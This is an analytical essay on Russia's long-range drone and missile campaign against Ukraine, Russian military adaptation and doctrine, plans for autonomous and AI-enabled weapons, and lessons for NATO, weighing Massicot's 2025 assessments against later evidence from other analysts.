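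One-way attack drones make the defenders' task even harder. Kremenetskyi said that Russia spread its drones across all of Ukraine until March 2025. It then began concentrating them on one or a few cities, sending up to four waves at a target from different directions. For three or four days it would launch up to 100 drones a day and save the rest, then combine the saved drones with cruise and ballistic missiles in a much larger raid.

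Defenders cannot safely ignore the decoys in these raids, mostly a type called the Gerbera, because Russia has fitted some with warheads of up to 3 kilograms or with small anti-personnel mines. Massicot added that Russia also sends drones to map the positions of air-defence teams and detection networks.

She described several changes to the attack drones. Russian engineers had added dark paint and a special coating meant to make them harder to detect. The drones also flew faster and took less predictable routes, sometimes staying in Belarusian airspace along the border until the last moment. Near the target, some climbed and then dropped sharply to evade Ukrainian fire.

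Kremenetskyi explains how such changes defeat particular defences. Ukraine had a couple of thousand mobile teams with heavy machine guns on pickup trucks, a cheap way to shoot down slow drones. Russia began to fly its drones above 2 kilometres, out of the guns' reach. It also installed antennas with up to 16 channels, which are very hard to jam or deceive with false navigation signals. Some drones now carried 90 kilograms of explosive instead of 50, which shortened their range. The new Geran-3 had a jet engine and could reach 600 kilometres an hour, more than three times the speed of the basic Shahed, so defenders had much less time to react.

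Massicot and Kremenetskyi agree on most of this, but their accounts are not fully independent. She spoke after him, referred to his account several times and had met Ukrainian air-defence teams herself. John Hardie, the third panellist, also said that more drones were getting through. Massicot still credited Ukraine with intercepting most missiles, particularly cruise missiles, and said this was one reason Russia was expanding production of ballistic missiles.

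The speakers differed somewhat on what Russia wanted from the campaign. Kremenetskyi stressed terror against civilians, while Hardie said Russia also aimed to weaken the war effort, and mentioned a strike on a Ukrainian drone company. Massicot thought Russia hoped to use up Ukraine's air defences, break its will to fight and empty frontline cities such as Kharkiv. She thought Russia knew how slowly Western factories made interceptors and wanted to convince Western governments that they could never make enough. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe a long effort to erode Ukraine's economy and rear areas after Russia failed to win quickly with missiles in 2022. A single raid can serve several of these purposes, so it is not possible to tell from the targets alone which matters most to Moscow.

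The briefing's moderator said UN human rights monitors had counted 232 civilians killed and 1,343 injured in June 2025, the worst month in three years.

### How many drones Russia launches

Massicot said at the briefing that Russian attacks had grown from 100 drones a day in January 2025 to "500–700 on average". This is much too high for a daily average. Ukraine's air force counted 6,129 launches in July 2025, or about 198 a day. Kremenetskyi's total of 5,635 by 24 July comes to about 235 a day, less than half her lower figure.

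Her range does fit the largest raids. Kremenetskyi put the biggest night in July at 723 drones and one in June at 506. Russia saves up drones between major attacks, so the number launched on such a night is a poor guide to the number on an ordinary day.

Massicot gave no source for her January figure, so the rate of growth is uncertain. If Russia launched 100 drones a day in January, launches roughly doubled by July, but by her numbers they rose five- to sevenfold. If about 60 percent were attack drones, as Kremenetskyi estimated, then by the air force's count Russia launched about 120 attack drones a day in July. That is still a heavy burden for the defenders, who must also deal with the decoys.

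### Steering long-range drones in flight

A Geran drone on a programmed route cannot follow a moving lorry. Russia tried to change this by fitting long-range drones with terminals for Starlink, the American satellite internet service, so that operators could steer them by live video. Meduza (2026) reports that the defence ministry's lead drone unit used Geran and Gerbera drones this way to hit moving vehicles on the road between Pokrovsk and Dnipro, one of Ukraine's main supply routes.

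In February 2026, SpaceX restricted this use of Starlink by deregistering the unauthorised terminals at Ukraine's request. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the episode as a sign that live control, once typical of short-range FPV drones, had extended to distances previously associated with strategic weapons.

Russia then turned to mesh networks, in which a chain of radio relays passes the signal along. According to Meduza, this only partly solved the problem, because operators still could not reliably control a drone over the last few hundred metres. Autonomous guidance would remove the need for an operator over that distance, but when Russia tried it on Lancets, they became less accurate against moving, camouflaged targets. By the spring of 2026, Russia had shown that it could hunt vehicles far behind the front, but it had lost its most dependable way of doing so.

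Russia may also be extending the reach of smaller weapons. After a raid in March 2026, fragments of a Lancet turned up near Independence Square in central Kyiv. Markic (2026), in *Ukraine, the case of the LANCET loitering munition over Kyiv*, found this striking because the city should be beyond the Lancet's range. A larger drone may have carried it most of the way. Rubikon has already experimented with this method, using a plywood drone called the Molniya to carry FPV drones.

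### Drone attacks on civilians in Kherson

Kherson lies on the right bank of the Dnipro, within reach of Russian drone crews across the river. Massicot told the Helsinki Commission that these crews attacked military supplies around the city and deliberately targeted civilians, a practice that people call a "human safari". She described attacks on people carrying groceries, women on bicycles and a toddler in a playpen in his backyard. She said this had been happening since late 2022, when Russian troops had to leave the city.

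She then read out a May 2025 finding from the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine. The commission concluded that Russian forces had committed the crime against humanity of murder, and the war crime of attacking civilians, through drone attacks on the right bank in Kherson province. It found that the main purpose of the attacks was to spread terror among the population.

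The evidence of intent is stronger for small-drone attacks on people in the street than for many of the strikes on large cities. An operator who steers a drone by its camera can usually see whom he is about to hit, so repeated attacks of this kind are much harder to explain as errors. Massicot believes that Russia sometimes aims at civilian buildings in large cities too, but she points out that it also fires old anti-ship missiles there, which have no real accuracy in a built-up area.

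Massicot warned that the same behaviour could appear elsewhere along the front, even during a ceasefire, unless a settlement included careful safeguards.

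## How fast Russia adapts and what it means for future war

In October 2025 Massicot wrote that Ukraine had held its own largely because it innovated better than Russia, and that this advantage was "now eroding". She expected faster and more numerous drone attacks in the following months, more missiles getting past Ukraine's defences, and greater danger on the approaches to the front. But she thought these changes might not bring Russia a dramatic breakthrough, because Ukraine still had strong defences and plenty of drones and artillery. Russia could keep making slow gains in the Donbas, with heavy loss of life, and hope that NATO would tire of the war.

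### Inventing, copying and spreading

In her remark about innovation, Massicot does not distinguish between inventing a weapon or tactic before the enemy does, quickly copying one of the enemy's, and getting one into use across the whole force. Russia is much better at some of these than at others.

Ukraine has usually innovated first, although fibre-optic drones are a major exception. Kofman (2026), in *The Next Russia Threat*, judges the Russian military slower at tactical innovation. Rob Lee says in the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* that Russia closed the gap for a while in 2025 but never surpassed Ukraine, which is close to what Massicot wrote at the time. Some writers went further, including Kirichenko (2025), who put Russia ahead that December in *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war*. By the next summer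 he had reversed his verdict in *From Moscow to Crimea, Ukraine is winning the drone war against Russia*.

Russia copies faster than it invents. Kofman says each side typically takes three to four months to replicate the other's tactics or technology. A normal Russian weapons programme takes far longer, so most of this copying must happen outside the normal system. New organisations also take longer, and Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces came a year after Ukraine's. Russia cannot copy everything, and Lee says it has nothing comparable to Starlink, which Ukrainian forces still use.

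Kofman gives Russia more credit for spreading a solution across a large force. Russia made more than 70,000 large one-way attack drones in 2025 and has contracted for at least 100,000 more in 2026. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of small drones a year. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn estimate in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* that Ukraine made about four million robotic and autonomous systems in 2025, and they expect it to make five to six million in 2026. Russia's numerical advantage is therefore clearest in long-range drones.

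Adopting one solution widely also has risks. Russia invested heavily in fibre-optic drones, and the price of a 50-kilometre spool of cable then rose from around $300 to around $2,500. Ukraine buys much of its cable from the same Chinese suppliers but relies on cable far less. Pilots are harder to get than drones. Dmytro Putiata, the Ukrainian drone operator who studied Rubikon with Lee, told the Kyiv Independent that a Russian drive to recruit students met only 16 percent of its target in four months.

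### The test of 2026

Russian advances largely stalled in the first months of 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine killed or seriously wounded 35,203 Russian soldiers in April. Russia occupied 141 square kilometres that month, according to the Ukrainian monitoring group DeepState, which works out to about 250 casualties per square kilometre. The casualty figure is Ukraine's own and may be too high. Kofman estimates that Russia has signed up more than 400,000 soldiers a year since 2023, or about 33,000 a month, which would barely replace losses on that scale.

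The larger change was that Ukraine greatly expanded its "middle strikes", attacks on targets roughly 20 to 200 kilometres behind the front. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in early May that strikes beyond 20 kilometres had doubled since March and quadrupled since February. The Centre for Information Resilience, which investigates the war through open sources, recorded attacks on nearly 80 Russian air-defence and electronic-warfare systems in March and April, and each system lost makes later raids easier.

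The American-developed Hornet, one of the drones in this campaign, costs about $5,000 and can fly up to 200 kilometres. A Lancet with a similar range and warhead costs about $68,000. Video from Ukraine's Azov Corps showed Hornets hunting supply vehicles around Mariupol, up to 160 kilometres behind the front. Putiata said Russia kept its supplies and command posts 60 to 80 kilometres back before the campaign, then moved them to 100 or 120 kilometres, in some cases back into Russia.

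The most outdated part of Massicot's 2025 account is her claim that Ukraine could no longer hit Russian command centres, stockpiles and supply lines as easily as in 2022 and 2023. She attributed this to Russia's improved electronic countermeasures and adjusted missile defences. Kofman agrees that Russia reorganised its supplies and command well enough to blunt weapons such as HIMARS. However, he says that Ukraine's newer weapons, cheap one-way attack drones with automated targeting, are now "wreaking havoc" on Russian logistics.

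Russia's own attacks on Ukrainian supply routes began losing effect in late 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*. It attributes part of the decline to a Ukrainian campaign to kill Rubikon's operators, which began by August 2025, two months before Massicot's essay appeared. Russia still had some success against Ukrainian logistics in January 2026, before it lost access to Starlink.

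Farther away, Ukrainian drones repeatedly hit refineries and oil ports. Reuters estimated that these attacks made Russia cut oil production by 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day in April. Even so, its oil revenue was higher than a year earlier, because the war in Iran had raised prices and the United States had temporarily eased some sanctions.

Analysts disagree about how much all this has changed the war. Horowitz and colleagues point out that Ukraine retook 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days in February. But the Belfer Center's *Has Russian-Ukraine War Reached Turning Point Favoring Ukraine?* (2026) finds, using DeepState's data, that Russia still gained territory overall between January and 20 June, though more slowly. By that count, Russia last had a net monthly loss in autumn 2023. The two findings are compatible because Ukraine can retake ground in one place while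 losing more elsewhere. The military analyst Daniel Davis argues in Defense Priorities' *Ukraine's 'turned tide' doesn't comport 'with basic military reality'* (2026) that strikes on refineries and supply hubs do not stop Russia from fighting a long war of attrition. Horowitz and colleagues are more impressed by the strikes, but they too doubt that Ukraine's progress has made a settlement more likely.

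The War on the Rocks summary of the July 2026 podcast, *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot*, is the website's own description and attributes no particular view to Massicot. In an interview with Miller and Weiss the next month, she said that Ukraine's mid-range strikes were causing shortages of food, water and petrol in Crimea, and that angry civilians were leaving. But she saw no sign that the Kremlin was under enough pressure to change course. She said Russia was experimenting with larger mechanised assaults, and that Ukraine had just defeated an assault by 20 or 30 tanks and armoured vehicles. She thought a much larger attack in several places might cause problems for Ukraine, but vehicles came under fire as soon as they gathered. She saw nothing that would solve this problem for either army within six months.

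Most of Massicot's 2025 forecast held. Russia achieved no breakthrough, and its largest raids grew. It launched 1,567 drones on 13 and 14 May 2026, compared with a little over 700 on the biggest night of July 2025. The monthly average rose much less. Kofman puts it at 6,500, slightly above the 6,129 that Ukraine's air force counted in July 2025. Ukraine says it stopped 94 percent of the drones in the May raid, and an adviser to its defence ministry credited interceptor drones with stopping about 30 percent of Russia's attack drones. Interceptors are small, cheap aircraft that Ukraine can make in large numbers.

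Her warning about missiles looks stronger. She said that by August Russia had realised that Kyiv was out of Patriot interceptors, its main defence against ballistic missiles, and that Russia was increasing its attacks. Her claim that Ukraine's advantage in innovation was eroding described 2025 well, but the trend did not continue into the spring of 2026.

Russia kept adapting. In October 2026, *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) described long-range drones with cameras and mesh networks making precision strikes on Kyiv. In the spring, operators had still struggled to control such drones over the last few hundred metres. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that Russia had been using mesh networks for long-range drones since late 2025. Russia therefore needed most of a year to turn these networks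 into a useful substitute for Starlink, much longer than Kofman's three to four months.

### The dispute over doctrine

In August 2025 the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, concluded that Russia had made no fundamental shift in doctrine, its basic idea of how to win, despite its new weapons and tactics. *Is the Russian Military Adapting Effectively to the Drone Age?*, a New York Times article (MacFarquhar, 2026), reports that the study found many Russian military thinkers expect some new technology to neutralise drones, so that the army could go back to manoeuvring large forces. The study found "little thinking about alternative operational concepts".

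Aleksandr Golts judges Russia's adaptation more harshly. In his paper for *Russia's Way of War* (Golts and Bendett, 2025), he argues that the armed forces have failed to use their combat experience to modernise and that the Kremlin has returned to a modified Soviet model. He told MacFarquhar that there was a lot of innovation in the war, but called Russia's current tactics "a road to nowhere". When Russia assembles a larger force to follow its small assault teams, Ukraine rushes in reinforcements.

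According to Kofman, Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, concluded from the failures of 2022 that the military was not Soviet enough, meaning it had too few troops, reserves and formations for a war of attrition. The general staff also abolished the Joint Strategic Commands, headquarters meant to direct different branches together, after failing to use them as intended. Kofman thinks this made the military less integrated. This case is a useful comparison with Massicot's five steps of learning because Russia carried out a wrong lesson.

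Massicot concedes much of this criticism. She said in MacFarquhar's January 2026 article that Russian specialists had concluded that the way the forces are organised cannot keep pace with how the war is being fought. It was not clear what would come next. Her 2025 essay also describes the changes so far as interim. Russian officials are discussing a much wider review of operational concepts, military theory and long-term procurement.

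Massicot and the Center for Naval Analyses draw different conclusions from some of the same evidence. Massicot reports that Russian officials have made protecting large armoured assaults from new threats a top research priority. She considers this a sign that they understand the problem, and says they also plan to change the force's design. The Center for Naval Analyses thinks the same wish to bring back large manoeuvres suggests that Russia has not accepted how much has changed. Massicot has the better case that Russia is learning, but her critics are right that it so far has no new way to turn a small break-in into a large advance.

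Some Russians want more radical change. Yury Baluyevsky, a former chief of the general staff, and the analyst Ruslan Pukhov have questioned whether the tank still has any value. A Russian text in the newsletter Russia Analyzed calls the war a "drone revolution" and argues that drone warfare can grow faster than anyone can find ways to overcome it, the opposite of waiting for technology to restore the old way of fighting. Such writing is evidence of a debate, but it doesn't show which side the general staff will take.

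### Rebuilding after the war

Russia has often failed to learn after its wars. Massicot notes that knowledge from Afghanistan and Syria did not spread beyond the relatively small groups who fought there, and that reforms failed in the 1990s and early 2000s when money and political support collapsed. She expects this time to be different because Russia now has the institutions, funding and leadership for a thorough review. She compares the present effort to Soviet learning after the Second World War.

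Massicot may be too optimistic about Russia's finances. Kofman cites an estimate that Russia spends about 8 percent of its GDP on the military, roughly double the pre-war level, but says its economy has stagnated since 2025 and skilled workers are scarce. Connolly (2026), in *Red Star Rising*, expects Russia to have forces by 2030 that are large enough to threaten NATO's eastern flank, but without broad improvements in quality. He also finds that Russia's rebuilding relies more on a few foreign partners than on transforming its own industry. Massicot herself warns that lasting sanctions would seriously limit Russia's access to good equipment, and that an expensive procurement programme would drain resources.

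Massicot defines reconstitution as regaining the ability to carry out combat missions, so counts of soldiers and tanks measure only part of it. Kofman adopts her definition. The Russian military has grown from about 850,000 active personnel before the war to 1.3 million, and it probably has at least as many armoured vehicles as in 2022. But it has lost many of the battalion and regimental commanders who knew how to run a large offensive, and replacing them takes much longer than manufacturing new drones. New assault troops often get no more than two weeks of training.

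Kofman estimates that Russia will need five to seven years to become a major threat again, though it could use force in more limited ways soon after the war. Massicot describes a decade-long rebuilding effort. These estimates differ less than they seem to, because Russia could threaten a neighbour well before it finished rebuilding. A raid into a Baltic state, for example, would need far fewer troops than an invasion of Poland.

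Massicot, Kofman and the Institute for the Study of War all expect drones to supplement Russia's old army rather than replace it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military* predicts a hybrid force by 2030 that combines parts of the pre-2022 structure, adaptations from the present war and more precision strike. The institute thinks Russia will very likely try to recover some form of mechanised manoeuvre. Kofman also expects more infantry and many more drone formations. He says that if production continues at current rates, Russia could have hundreds of thousands of large one-way attack drones in stock within a few years of the war's end.

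### Robots, swarms and artificial intelligence

Russian military experts have written that uncrewed systems will be the most important weapons of the century. Massicot reports that they foresee swarms of autonomous drones that overwhelm a defence, tiny drones that are hard to detect, and drones that look like birds or insects. After watching Ukraine use ground robots, the Russian military intends to invest more in them for guard duty, carrying supplies, and laying and clearing mines. It also wants robots for undersea surveillance.

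These plans use artificial intelligence mainly to help commanders and to improve weapons, including drones, air defences and hypersonic missiles. The tools for commanders would process information, speed up analysis and automate some orders. Russian strategists fear that without good tools their commanders will be overwhelmed by an enemy that has them. Massicot says Russian experts are considering how to field both decision systems and AI-enabled weapons by the early 2030s. She adds that investment is still relatively modest, which limits what Russia can do in the near term.

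The CSIS study of Russia's drone industry found in April 2026 that Russia had probably already used a fully autonomous drone, one that attacks without a person directing it, in combat. This is years earlier than the dates Massicot reports, but it does not show that she was wrong about investment. According to Meduza, Russia trails in the most advanced AI and has concentrated on adapting existing Western and Chinese models for particular drone tasks. CSIS analysts consider this work more advanced than Russia's public failures suggest. Adapting a model costs far less than developing one, so modest spending does not reliably indicate when such a weapon will first appear.

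Using a system for the first time is also very different from equipping a whole army with it, and autonomous guidance on the Lancet has already disappointed Russia. Ukraine already uses systems such as the TFL-1, which can finish an attack on its own if jamming cuts the link after a person has chosen the target. Meduza expects Russia to try to replicate the Hornet, which can also attack semi-autonomously.

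Russia may have more trouble with decision tools for headquarters than with autonomous drones. A drone's software has to recognise a vehicle in images from its own camera, but a command system depends on reports from many units. If officers keep reporting false positions, as Massicot says they do, their superiors will still get wrong answers, even if the system processes the reports faster.

### Lessons for NATO

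Massicot wants the United States and Europe to study the war more quickly and to look closely at what Russia is learning from it. She recommends buying more drones and adopting other innovations from the war. Several NATO organisations collect lessons, but she finds their work uneven and poorly connected, and says it has not yet thoroughly changed what member countries buy, how they train or how they plan to fight. She makes a similar criticism of Russia, which also studies the war better than it applies the results.

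American drone purchases give Massicot's argument some support. Horowitz and colleagues report that the Pentagon had ordered 22,320 drones through its new drone programme by June 2026, but that manufacturers had shipped fewer than 3,000. At its 2026 rate, Ukraine makes 3,000 drones in a few hours.

She also warns that Russia is passing its experience to China, Iran and North Korea. In her interview with Feldstein, she gives Iran's mass launches of Shaheds in the Gulf as a probable example. The similarity to Russian practice suggests that Iran learned from Russia, but Iran designed the Shahed and could have learned a good deal by watching the war. The evidence that these countries have helped Russia is firmer. Connolly describes Russia receiving Chinese components and machinery, Iranian drone designs and, reportedly, North Korean ammunition.

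Justin Bronk argues against copying Ukraine's reliance on small drones, which he thinks became so important partly because neither army controlled the air. NATO has far stronger air forces than Ukraine, so on this argument it would be a mistake to spend heavily on a substitute for them. Kofman agrees that a war between NATO and Russia would look different, and expects Russia's losses of aircraft and air defences to leave it more vulnerable to NATO airpower in the near term. But he warns that NATO forces have not adapted to some of Russia's changes and could suffer higher losses in the first days of a war.

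Bronk's argument is a good reason not to buy FPV drones in place of aircraft and artillery, but it is weaker against Massicot's advice on defence. In March 2026 she said that neither the Gulf states nor American forces in the region appeared to have copied Ukraine's cheap protection against Shaheds. They were shooting down most of the drones, but were using constant fighter patrols and missiles that they also needed against ballistic missiles. A Ukrainian Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,300, while even a basic Shahed-type drone costs at least $35,000. Countries with strong air forces still need such cheap defences, and Massicot wants them added to the fighters and missiles already at American bases and other key sites.
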